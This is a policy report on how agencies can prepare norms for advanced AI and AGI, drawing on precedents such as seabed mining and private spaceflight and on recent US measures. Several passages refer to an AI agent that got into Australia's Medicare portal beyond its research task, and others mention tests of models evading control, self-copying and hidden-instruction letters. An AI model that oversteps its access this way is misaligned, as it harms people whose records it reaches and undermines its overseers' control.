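Parts of the ocean floor have large deposits of cobalt, nickel and other metals. Before any company had mined these deposits commercially, governments agreed in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea on who would control the ones in international waters. The negotiators did not know when mining would become profitable, and scientists knew little about life on the deep ocean floor.

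The convention treats the minerals as the property of humankind as a whole. It created the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to license mining and share the benefits. The ISA was also supposed to have its own mining company, called the Enterprise, which has never mined anything. Private companies would have had to share their technology, and the convention limited how much they could produce.

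Several industrialised countries objected to these terms, and the United States refused to sign. A second agreement in 1994 dropped the compulsory sharing of technology and the production limits, gave industrialised countries more influence over decisions, and required the Enterprise to start with joint ventures. Many industrialised countries then joined, though the United States did not. The revision had taken 12 years, and much of the delay came from writing detailed economic terms, shaped by the politics and metal prices of the 1970s, for an industry that did not yet exist.

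The ISA has had regulations on exploration for years but is still writing its "Mining Code" for commercial extraction, which it began in 2014, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), which reports on international environmental talks. In July 2025 the 36 members of its council finished reading all 107 draft regulations line by line but were still far from agreement, according to Bottollier-Depois (2025) in *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*. In March 2026 they had yet to settle how to share the benefits, who would be liable for damage and how to compensate for environmental harm, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026). Another round of talks ended that July without a code, and by then 43 governments supported a moratorium on mining, according to Hutchins (2026) in *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework... again*.

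More than 40 years after the convention, the main rules are still unfinished. ISA members have consistently held that nobody may start mining until they adopt the regulations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). The deadlock has therefore had the effect of a ban, and commercial mining in international waters has not begun under the ISA. This outcome largely suits people who want to protect the ocean floor, but a country that needs more cobalt has good reason to be dissatisfied.

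The arrangement also depends on countries accepting it. In March 2025 the ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Reis de Carvalho, warned that any unilateral action "would constitute a violation of international law", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–28 March 2025* (2025). Later that year the US government began to fast-track deep-sea mining outside the ISA. In July 2026, members reaffirmed that only the ISA may regulate such mining. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes how they also discussed asking an international tribunal about activity outside the convention, while the ISA was in court with some of its exploration contractors.

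The default is reversed for AI, because a company may usually train and release a model unless a law stops it. Companies could therefore keep releasing new models during 12 years of talks about an AI code. AI is also easier to hide than seabed mining, which needs large ships in a known part of the ocean.

Agencies can still set the default for their own systems. A benefits office could decide that no AI model may stop anyone's payments until the office has approved a procedure for appeals. Claimants would then remain protected even if the office took three years to agree on the procedure. But the office might also go without useful tools during that time, just as the world has gone without seabed cobalt.

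Some people want a different kind of AI norm, an early agreement on how to share the profits of AGI. The economic terms negotiated for the seabed in 1982 are a reason for caution. The seabed negotiators had a much clearer idea of what they were dividing than AGI negotiators would have now, but they still had to remove much of what they had written.

### Commercial human spaceflight

In 2004 the US Congress set a norm of restraint in advance for private spaceflight by barring the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from issuing most rules on the safety of people aboard private spacecraft. Companies need a licence from the FAA to launch a spacecraft, though the agency does not build them. Congress wanted to limit the burden on an emerging industry, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Supporters call the moratorium a learning period because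 companies can gain experience before regulators write rules.

The ban was always partial. The FAA must still make sure that a launch doesn't endanger people on the ground, so it has requirements for crew training and putting out cabin fires. Operators must inform everyone on board in writing about the risks. The FAA may also issue rules in response to a serious or fatal injury, as the Alliance for Space Development's *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent* points out.

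The moratorium was meant to last eight years (Congressional Research Service, 2024), but Congress has since extended it at least seven times (Congressional Research Service, 2024, for extensions up to March 2024; Congressional Research Service update, 2024, and Congressional Research Service, *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, 2025, for later dates).

| When Congress acted | New end of the moratorium |
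|---|---|
| 2004 | After eight years |
| 2012 | October 1, 2015 |
| 2015 | October 1, 2023 |
| 2023 | January 1, 2024, then March 9, 2024 |
| 2024 | May 11, 2024, then January 1, 2025 |
| By February 2025 | January 1, 2028 |

If Congress keeps to the last date, the eight-year period will have lasted 23 years. The Alliance for Space Development, which supports the industry, has asked for at least another eight years.

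The safety record seems to favour waiting. By May 2025 no passenger or government astronaut had died on a private mission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). One crew member died and another was injured in a 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo. The following year, Congress extended the moratorium by eight years.

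But there have been few flights to learn from. GAO counted 38 private US launches and re-entries with people aboard from 2018 to 2023, compared with 338 without. Thirty-eight flights without a death are weak evidence of safety, because there would be about a 5 percent chance of that even if one flight in 13 killed someone. The industry grew more slowly than Congress had expected in 2004. This partly supports the moratorium, since rules written that year would have applied to almost nobody and might have been designed for the wrong vehicles.

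The FAA used some of the time to prepare. In 2017 it gave Congress a list of "readiness indicators" for judging when the industry and the agency could move to a new safety framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2024). It later hired RAND to make an independent assessment, set up a committee with industry in 2023 to discuss future rules, and began recruiting staff. Congress nevertheless kept setting expiry by calendar date. An expiry date doesn't force anyone to look at the evidence if the legislature can postpone it whenever it approaches, sometimes by a few months in an unrelated spending law.

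This is the closest American precedent for the learning period Thierer has proposed for AI, but it is narrow. It postpones rules that protect passengers who have read about the danger and chosen to board. The FAA kept its power to protect everyone else, including people on the ground. Patients whose records were on Services Australia's systems were like the people on the ground, because they had not agreed to any risk when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal.

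An AI law that followed this model closely would let agencies regulate harm to bystanders and delay only the rules that protect willing users. It would also need a duty to report incidents, because some are much harder to notice than a spacecraft breaking up in flight. The Medicare breach, for example, went unnoticed for weeks.

### Comparing the five

| Case | Kind of norm | Did the body that set it build the technology? | How it has changed | Hold over money or licences |
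|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary protection | Short treaty duty, with voluntary guidance | COSPAR no, but NASA led the work | A panel revises the guidance every few years | NASA's control of its own missions and equipment |
| Recombinant DNA | Conditions on research funding | Partly | Over two years for the first major revision, then about every three months | Strong over grant holders, none over companies |
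| Nanotechnology | One-time study | No | The study was not repeated | None |
| Deep-sea mining | Detailed treaty, with licences | No, though the ISA was meant to mine | Second agreement after 12 years | Licences, for countries that accept the treaty |
| Private spaceflight | Ban on most new safety rules | No | Congress has repeatedly extended it | Launch licences, but little say over occupant safety |

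The norms that adapted best kept their details out of treaties and statutes. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty has needed no amendment in almost 60 years because it states an aim and leaves out technical details. COSPAR keeps those in separate guidelines, so it can correct a mistake about Europa without a treaty amendment. The seabed negotiators put production limits into the convention itself, so removing them took another international agreement. For an agency writing about AGI, this favours a short statement of purpose, such as keeping a person able to stop any system that affects someone's safety, with technical guidance in a separate document.

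Norms need more than an easy way to change them. Congress often passed laws altering the spaceflight moratorium, but always to extend it. COSPAR and NIH asked scientists to review the evidence before each major revision, and those scientists could recommend tightening or relaxing a rule. An agency could copy this by giving reviewers of its AI norms questions to answer, such as how many incidents staff have reported and what caused them.

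Frequent revision matters more for AI than it did in most of these cases because AI develops faster. Space missions take years to plan, and a developer could train and release several AI models in that time. COSPAR even exempted missions in advanced stages of development from its 2026 rules. Of the five cases, only NIH's guidelines after 1978 changed at a pace comparable to AI's.

The differences in power are harder for agencies to overcome. NIH paid the scientists it wanted to influence, and NASA could refuse to let partners use its antennas and rockets, to which they often had no good alternative. An agency that buys AI can make demands too, but its suppliers have many other customers. On AGI, most agencies that do not build AI are closer to the National Research Council, which could inform people but not direct them. Its study was useful even so, which suggests that agencies with weak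 powers need not stay silent, though they have reason to doubt that a published norm would restrain a developer.

None of the five cases shows outsiders setting a norm in advance and clearly changing how a rich, fast-moving private industry behaved. The nearest example is companies voluntarily sending their plans for recombinant DNA work to NIH, but biotechnology was then a very small industry. The choice of cases may partly explain this gap. Airliners and medicines would make regulators look much more effective, but many of the rules for both followed crashes and poisonings, so they are poor evidence about acting early.

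The outcomes are also hard to interpret. Nobody caught a disease from a Moon rock or, as far as anyone knows, from a recombinant bacterium. The precautions may have worked, or the danger may never have been serious. Scientists gradually relaxed both sets of rules and nothing went wrong, which suggests that the danger was small. They could do this because each experiment was limited and a laboratory could contain it. An agency can likewise test a chatbot one office at a time. Testing a system that might copy itself across a network would be much riskier, because the first failure could be hard to reverse.

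## What have agencies done since 2025, and with what powers?

The National Institutes of Health could make biologists follow its early DNA guidelines because it paid for their research. An agency that wants to influence AI also needs some power over the people it addresses, and a US agency must get that power from a statute. No federal statute gives a civilian agency general authority over AGI, so since 2025 agencies have relied mostly on their existing powers to plan, buy, prosecute and test.

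### What US law allows

Congress decides what each agency may do. The president can direct how agencies use their powers, but an executive order can't give them powers that Congress has not granted. An agency that claims authority over AGI must base that claim on existing laws, most of which were passed before ChatGPT was released.

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if the reading was reasonable. The Court ended that practice in June 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, though they can consider an agency's expertise.

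The aviation regulator might claim that its duty to keep flying safe lets it set training standards for any AI able to disrupt air traffic. Before 2024, it could have argued that "safety" is a vague word and that its reading was reasonable. Now a court would ask whether Congress had given an aviation agency control over AI laboratories, and would probably say no. *Loper Bright* leaves agencies more room where Congress explicitly gives them a choice, for example by telling them to set "reasonable" standards.

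Another obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to show that Congress clearly authorised any power it claims over something of vast economic and political importance. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a rule from the workplace safety regulator that told employers of about 84 million people to require Covid-19 vaccination or regular tests. The Court reasoned that Congress had asked the regulator to deal with dangers at work, but Covid was a danger almost everywhere. An agency that tried to restrict AGI because it might harm the agency's own sector would meet the same objection, since AGI could harm nearly every sector.

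Agencies keep the powers that Congress plainly gave them, however capable AI becomes. The Food and Drug Administration can demand evidence about the software in a medical device because Congress put it in charge of medical devices. It would keep that authority even if the software became an AGI, and would not need to decide whether the software was one.

Guidance is easier to issue than a rule. An agency that wants to bind the public usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer the important ones. Guidance is exempt from these steps, but companies can ignore it, and a court can strike it down if officials treat it as compulsory. Purchasing conditions are also easier to impose than rules, because the government can choose what it buys, within the laws on fair competition, and suppliers agree to the conditions when they sign a contract. However, the conditions don't bind companies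 that choose not to seek the contract.

The table shows the main federal measures, two of which name AGI.

| Measure | Legal basis | Subject | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon committee on the future of AI | Defence act for 2026, Section 1535 | AGI, by name | The Defense Department |
| AGI Preparedness Initiative | Proposed amendment, June 2026 | AGI, by name | The Defense Department, if Congress enacts it |
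| Pentagon team to assess models | Defence act for 2026, Section 1533 | AI in use or under consideration | The department, and suppliers indirectly |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement, October 2026 | AI in general | Government bodies |
| Justice Department task force | Attorney general's memorandum, October 2026 | Crimes and lawsuits involving AI | Prosecutors |
| Government preview of new models | Executive order, June 2026 | The newest models, mainly their security risks | Companies that volunteer |

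### Planning: the Pentagon's duty to think about AGI

Congress passes a defence policy law every year, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The 2026 act, enacted in December 2025, ordered the secretary of defense to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The full provision is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

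The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee together. The law names 13 posts in all, including the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the officials in charge of research, purchasing, intelligence and the budget, and the department's chief digital and AI officer. The secretary may add others, but the law does not require a seat for an independent scientist.

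The committee has six duties:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including AI that approaches or reaches AGI
- analyse how current models and other technologies, such as new kinds of chip, could lead to AGI over several time horizons
- assess what adversaries might do with AI, including whether they are pursuing AGI
- study how advanced AI in the department's own networks would affect training, resources and future commanders
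- develop a strategy that keeps human decision-making where appropriate, with ways for people to override an AI system, and estimates the money and staff needed
- study the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, and prepare defences against it

Like most documents on the subject, the law doesn't define AGI. The wording of the first duty partly avoids the problem, because officials can usually tell whether a system is more advanced than those they have, even if they disagree about what to call it. But the standard changes with every release, so a policy the committee drafts in the spring for the next generation of models might describe the current generation by autumn.

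The law requires the committee to meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The department must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee ends on December 31, 2027, 11 months after the report is due.

In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign as of June 30 that the department had formed the committee on time or held a meeting. The law does not require the department to announce either, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it missed the deadline. Still, three months after that deadline, the committee had no public work to judge.

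Basumallik and colleagues worry more about what happens after the committee forms. It has no staff or budget of its own, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members are very busy and could send subordinates who can draft a report but can't settle a dispute between the Army and the Navy. Some committees like this have helped the department modernise its software, but others have mainly reassured Congress that someone was working on a problem.

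Outside attention could help. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress keep asking, especially during 2027, when the committee will have no deadlines until it closes.

Despite these weaknesses, Section 1535 is much stronger than the appendix on AGI that NASA staff wrote in 2021. Section 1535 sets a deadline for a report and names the people responsible, and Congress can call them to a hearing if they don't deliver it.

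#### A proposal to go further

Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina offered a much more detailed plan in June 2026. As Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, set it out, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would run a permanent "AGI Preparedness Initiative". The initiative would:

- define several tiers of AGI according to their effects on national security
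- hold war games about crises involving AGI, some of them classified
- write response plans that cover how to work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters
- look for gaps in the department's legal powers, staff and relationships
- plan how to stop adversaries from stealing the most dangerous systems, drawing on the rules for nuclear secrets

The amendment defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across many fields, including cyberattack, persuasion, research and self-improvement. This definition requires more than ordinary human ability, and it also covers ASI because it has no upper limit. Officials would still disagree about how many fields are enough.

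Harrigan put unusual emphasis on expertise. At least half of the initiative's technical staff would need graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. Staff would also spend periods of at least 90 days at leading AI companies and laboratories. This would address the shortage of knowledge that critics of early action cite, though people who rotate through a company may adopt its view of its own problems.

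One clause would have the department assess whether to start its own secure project to develop AGI. If the department went ahead, it would become a developer, with the same interest in its own model that a company has. The clause would require only an assessment, but it shows how a plan to prepare for AGI can turn into a plan to build it.

Harrigan filed the amendment with the House Rules Committee, which decides what the full House may vote on. It is unclear how far the amendment got. In July, Basumallik and colleagues listed AI provisions in the House and Senate drafts of the 2027 defence act, including incident reporting within the department, wider use of AI agents and more competition among suppliers. They did not mention an AGI initiative, but one could still have been added, because members can amend a bill after its committee draft. While it remains a proposal, the amendment gives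 officials no new power or duty.

### Coordinating: the Super Intelligence Force

The September 2026 order that renamed AI, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), shows the limits of presidential power. It covers websites, letters, reports and other documents that are not statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Because Trump could not rewrite the statutes himself, his science adviser had to send Congress the proposed new definition and suggested changes to other laws, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

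The 60 days allowed for this ended on November 28. If Congress adopted a definition based on what systems can do, agencies would have a statutory term to build on. Putting the new label on the old definition would not change their authority.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). The force is to coordinate federal work on AI and deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

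The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government, according to STL.News, which cites Reuters. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's. The force will also review how people report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use "existing authorities" to respond better.

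That phrase suggests that the force will not have new powers, but its leaders have powers in their own jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, Michael influences what the Pentagon develops and buys, Kupor can make it easier or harder to hire AI specialists, and Clayton can ask intelligence agencies what other countries are building. If the force persuades these four offices to act together, it could achieve a good deal without a new law. But it could not order a company to delay a model unless one of those offices already had that power.

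ExecutiveGov traces the force to the September 29 order, whereas Gulf News describes Trump as creating it in a social media post five days later. The difference matters because a post is easier to reinterpret or forget than an order, which normally states what a body must do and which agencies must help it. Officials can point to the order's text when another department refuses.

A more basic criticism is that the force's first task, keeping America ahead in AI, may make it hesitate to recommend anything that slows the leading companies. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". On the day of the renaming order, AI companies also signed a voluntary accord that Fortune describes as self-policing. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the choice to work with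 companies instead of regulating them. Casar's objection to companies judging their own tolerance for risk also applies to that accord.

A supporter could reply that the force brings together the public, infrastructure operators and companies, which no other federal body now does for AI. Its review of incident reporting would also help every agency that depends on developers to admit their mistakes. The February report should help show which side is right. If it recommends a duty to report and names an enforcer, the force will have done something useful for both present AI and AGI.

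### Enforcing: prosecutors and the FTC

Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force in the Justice Department in a memorandum dated October 13, 2026, and the department announced it on November 5. Two of his senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, can chair it on his behalf. It includes the FBI and the divisions that handle criminal, civil, antitrust, fraud and national security cases, according to ExecutiveGov.

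The task force coordinates cases that involve AI and proposes which threats deserve priority. It will also write guidance on how to prosecute these cases and how to judge whether a company's internal controls are good enough. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it as they seek to open an investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. Blanche's memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval, and it lets prosecutors skip the notification in an emergency. The memorandum states that notification should not slow investigations, but National Law Review expects that it will.

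The department has gained no new crimes to prosecute. The memorandum is about "misuse" of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Existing law covers much of this, since using a chatbot to steal money is still theft.

Misuse is a less useful idea when an AI agent does something nobody asked for. The main US law against computer intrusion applies to people who *intentionally* get into a computer without permission. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI's staff had asked for research on medical spending. A US prosecutor with a similar case would have to find a person who intended the intrusion, or rely on another law. The difficulty would grow with more capable agents that choose more of their own methods.

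Weiss said the department would press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave and would strengthen routine reporting on the technology's risks, according to ExecutiveGov. Guidance on internal controls isn't a rule, but it could influence companies that want to avoid prosecution.

The new task force also absorbed the staff and open cases of an AI task force that the department had set up in January 2026, largely to challenge state AI laws under an executive order of December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by linking American leadership in AI to national security and economic dominance. The same officials may therefore prosecute people who misuse AI and sue states that try to regulate it. Both are lawful uses of the department's powers, but a state official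 might hesitate to report an incident to those officials.

The FTC's authority is broader. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. Unlike most agencies, it can also order companies to answer questions, and it can do so without suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies how they test companion chatbots and protect children who use them. It has since opened an inquiry into frontier developers, which does not mean that any of them has broken the law.

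In law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A company that released an agent it knew to be prone to breaking into customers' accounts could plausibly meet this test. A company that falsely advertised its product as AGI could be liable for deception. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation under these general powers. It usually obtains an order first, then fines the company if the company breaks the order.

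The FTC would also face the major questions doctrine if it tried to use its authority over "unfair" practices to license frontier models. It is therefore most useful on AGI for finding out what companies promise about their models and whether their own tests support those promises. But Ferguson's place on the force creates an awkward conflict, because he now helps lead a body that promotes American AI while his commission investigates some of the companies that build it.

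### Buying: more safeguards or fewer

The 2026 defence act also governs how the Pentagon assesses the AI it uses. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) gives the following deadlines.

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Form a team from across the department, led by the chief digital and AI officer |
| January 1, 2027 | Name the offices that will lead on AI in particular fields |
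| June 1, 2027 | Finish a standard framework for assessing models |
| January 1, 2028 | Assess every major AI system with it |
| December 31, 2030 | Close the team and hand its work to a permanent office |

The framework must cover performance, testing, security, documentation and compliance with ethical principles. It must also let the department use other agencies' assessments, so suppliers would not have to take the same test twice. Unlike the Futures Steering Committee, the team must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps.

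The schedule is slow for AI, since developers release new models many times a year and the department will have no standard framework until nearly 18 months after the act passed. Basumallik and colleagues accept that Congress sometimes sets impossibly short deadlines, but they think this one may be long enough to defeat the purpose.

They also question the definition of a "major" system, which requires at least 500 users a year in the department and excludes systems used only for research or testing. A very powerful model that 50 military planners rely on would fall outside it. The definition is a reasonable way to limit paperwork for ordinary software but a poor guide to where the first AGI would appear, because that system would probably be expensive and secret at first, and have few users.

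Meanwhile, on June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to revise their purchasing so that they can adopt the newest models quickly (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*). The framework for assessing the models was due about eight months after that.

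The memorandum also requires these agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says many people see this as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic, which followed a February dispute over contract terms.

In this dispute, the government has used its power as a customer to ask for fewer restrictions, while people who want agencies to shape AI through contracts usually imagine them asking for more safety. The government can argue that elected officials and military commanders answer to the public in a way that companies setting usage policies do not. But a supplier may learn from the dispute that it can lose a contract by adding a safeguard, and it may apply that lesson to more capable models.

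Congress has pulled partly in the other direction. Section 1513 of the same act orders the Pentagon to set security practices for AI contractors, covering threats such as disloyal employees and tampering with training data. The department must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Hegseth seemed to have already chosen speed in a January 2026 strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

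Civilian agencies work under different rules. Two memoranda from OMB, the White House budget office, both from April 2025, cover most of what they do with AI. One sets the contract terms on data, ownership and changing suppliers that already apply to NASA. The other deals with use, and is stricter about "high-impact" AI, meaning a system whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to government services. For such a system, an agency has to:

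- test it before use and write an assessment of its likely effects
- monitor it afterwards
- train the people who operate it and keep suitable human oversight
- give people who are harmed by a decision a way to appeal
- seek the views of users and the public

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply with a requirement unless its chief AI officer waives that requirement in writing. The rules don't mention AGI, but an AGI that decided disability claims would be a high-impact system for the same reason that a simple scoring formula would be. The rules don't cover behaviour beyond the task, such as an agent exploring the rest of the network while correctly reading letters.

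### Testing: access without a veto

Two government bodies test frontier models as their main job. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both were called the "AI Safety Institute" until 2025.

| | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Voluntary standards, and tests for risks to national security | Research and tests on serious risks from advanced AI |
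| Early money | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | £100 million in 2023, for the taskforce that became the institute |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 | Voluntary arrangements with developers |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The UK institute's larger budget helped it build a technical staff of more than 100 by 2025, an unusually large number for a government body that works on AI. It studies cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and whether models could evade human control. Its tests include the steps a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as obtaining computing power and getting past identity checks. NASA's team had a similar concern in 2021, but the institute can measure the risk with these tests.

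The American centre's mandate is more focused on competition. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the centre and asked it to be industry's main contact for testing and to assess both American and foreign models. That September the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance and security. Such comparisons help an agency decide what to buy, but they don't show how far it can trust American models.

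Neither body can require a developer to hand over a model. Companies cooperate because they get free expert testing, want good relations with governments, and perhaps expect compulsory rules if they refuse. This gives the testers a reason to be tactful, since an institute that embarrassed a company might receive the next model later or get less time to test it.

The Congressional Research Service says the June 2026 executive order on AI security treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order creates a formal but still voluntary process for companies to show the government a powerful new model up to 30 days early, so that officials can prepare for security risks. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. The White House set a 60-day deadline for a framework on frontier models and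 a process for benchmarking them, so both were due by the start of August.

Thirty days is enough time to run many tests and fix an urgent weakness in well-maintained software, but not for an agency to replace old systems, as Australia's agencies found before the Medicare breach. Ninety days would help more, but companies that have already finished a model would have to wait longer.

The benchmarking is also classified, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Secrecy lets testers examine how well a model could attack real systems without publishing instructions. But most staff at a benefits office or a city hospital could not read the results. Testers would have to turn them into plain advice, such as which kinds of systems need attention before a model is released, and someone would have to get that advice to small agencies in time.

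Both bodies test current models, and neither has to decide whether a model is AGI. But their tests are the best source of information an outside agency has about the abilities that would make AGI dangerous. A long-term committee such as the Pentagon's would benefit from starting with their results.

### What one benefits agency could do

A benefits agency has almost none of the powers described above. It can't prosecute anyone, inspect a laboratory or demand access to a model before its release, but it can control its own staff and decisions and, within limits, its contracts. For example, a federal office that pays disability benefits might use a commercial AI model to summarise claimants' letters, and its managers might want the model to do more.

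Federal agencies already have to list their uses of AI each year, so the office needs no new authority to keep an inventory. Besides each tool's name and purpose, the office should record for its own use which databases the tool can read or change, whether it can send messages or run programs, which model it relies on, and who can switch it off. The inventory should include AI features that suppliers have added to ordinary software. If a warning arrives about a particular model, staff could then find every affected system in an hour or so.

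The office can ask its supplier to report any unauthorized access to the office's systems, including access by the supplier's own models during internal tests. The contract should set a short deadline for the first notice, perhaps 72 hours from discovery, even if the supplier does not yet know all the facts. Services Australia heard so late partly because OpenAI wanted to learn more first. The contract should also name a contact on each side, require the supplier to keep its logs, and let the office suspend the service without a penalty.

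A small office may find this hard to negotiate. Many agencies buy through central agreements, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. At that price, an agency has little money to withhold, though the companies clearly wanted government users. The office would do better to ask the central purchasing agency to put the clause in everyone's contract. Even then, the clause would bind only suppliers. If another company lost control of an agent, the office would still depend on the law or on that company's goodwill.

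**Tests before more autonomy.** The office can extend the model's role one step at a time, with a harder test before each step.

| What the model may do | Test before allowing it |
|---|---|
| Summarise a letter for a caseworker | Staff check its summaries of several hundred past letters |
| Ask a claimant for missing documents | It drafts requests for a month, and staff decide whether to send each one |
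| Recommend that a payment stop | Staff compare its advice with past decisions, including those that claimants overturned on appeal |
| Stop a payment without a person's decision | Not allowed |

The number of cases staff test limits how low an error rate they can show. If the model makes no serious mistakes in 300 randomly chosen cases, the office can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 1 percent, because a model with a 1 percent error rate would make none in 300 cases only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). That may be good enough for summaries that a caseworker will check. But in an office that handles 200,000 claims a year, a 1 percent error rate would affect 2,000 people. To show an error rate below 0.1 percent with the same confidence, staff would need about 3,000 cases with no serious mistakes.

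Random cases won't reveal every problem. The office should also give the model a forged document, a letter with hidden instructions, and a request the model lacks permission to carry out, to see whether it stops or tries to get around the restriction. The office should repeat these tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

The last row of the table has some support in law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the government must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. The Court later held that for disability benefits, a written chance to respond can be enough before the cut-off, with a full hearing afterwards. Neither case was about computers, but a claimant is entitled to a fair process whether a clerk or an AGI proposed the decision. The office can set itself a higher standard by keeping a person in charge of every decision to stop a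 payment.

Large federal agencies have a chief AI officer, but that person may be several levels away from the payment system. The office needs a named official who can suspend a tool immediately, and a deputy to cover nights and holidays. This official should receive incident notices, approve each expansion of the model's role and know whom to call at the security agencies. In most weeks, the job would take a fraction of one person's time. The office should practise a shutdown once or twice a year, because staff who have not processed claims by hand for a long time will be slow at it.

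All four steps concern AI that the office has or could buy now. Preparing for AGI would take very little extra time or money. Instead of commissioning a forecast, the official could read the public part of the Pentagon committee's report when it appears. They could also spend an afternoon each year with senior staff discussing what they would do if a model could handle every task in the office. Before the next contract, they should also decide which judgments people should continue to make.

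## How can such agencies contribute to national and international discussion?

A benefits office that tests its AI model with forged letters, or practises switching it off, has authority only over itself. But other offices can copy a method that works, and a standards committee or legislature may later write it into a standard or law. This process is slow and often fails, but it is the main way an agency without power over developers can affect what happens elsewhere.

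### How one agency's practice spreads

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* describes how norms spread between countries. First, a few committed people try to persuade governments, usually from inside an organisation that gives them a hearing. If enough governments agree, others follow quickly, partly because they want to look respectable. Finally, officials and professionals follow the norm out of habit, and hardly anyone argues about it.

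Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a new norm at roughly a third of all states. About 60 governments supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 had signed a treaty by the end of that year. Many norms never reach that point. Some weaken after reaching it, as when five European countries near Russia decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty.

It also matters which states agree. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if a norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. The landmine treaty could achieve a good deal without the United States, China and Russia, which never joined, because every country that signed gave up its own mines. A norm on how to train AGI would achieve very little without the United States and China, where the leading developers are.

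Norms about using AI are more like the landmine ban. If ten countries required a person to approve any decision to stop someone's benefits, claimants there would gain even if China did not adopt the rule. An agency that does not build AI therefore has a better chance of advancing a norm about use, which is also the subject it knows best.

The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, is probably the most widely copied agency document on AI. It sets out four tasks for an organisation: *govern* (decide who is responsible), *map* (work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), *measure* (test it) and *manage* (deal with the risks, if necessary by switching the system off).

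| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | A new law tells NIST to write a voluntary framework |
| July 2021 – August 2022 | NIST asks for comments, holds workshops and publishes drafts |
| January 2023 | NIST publishes the first full version |
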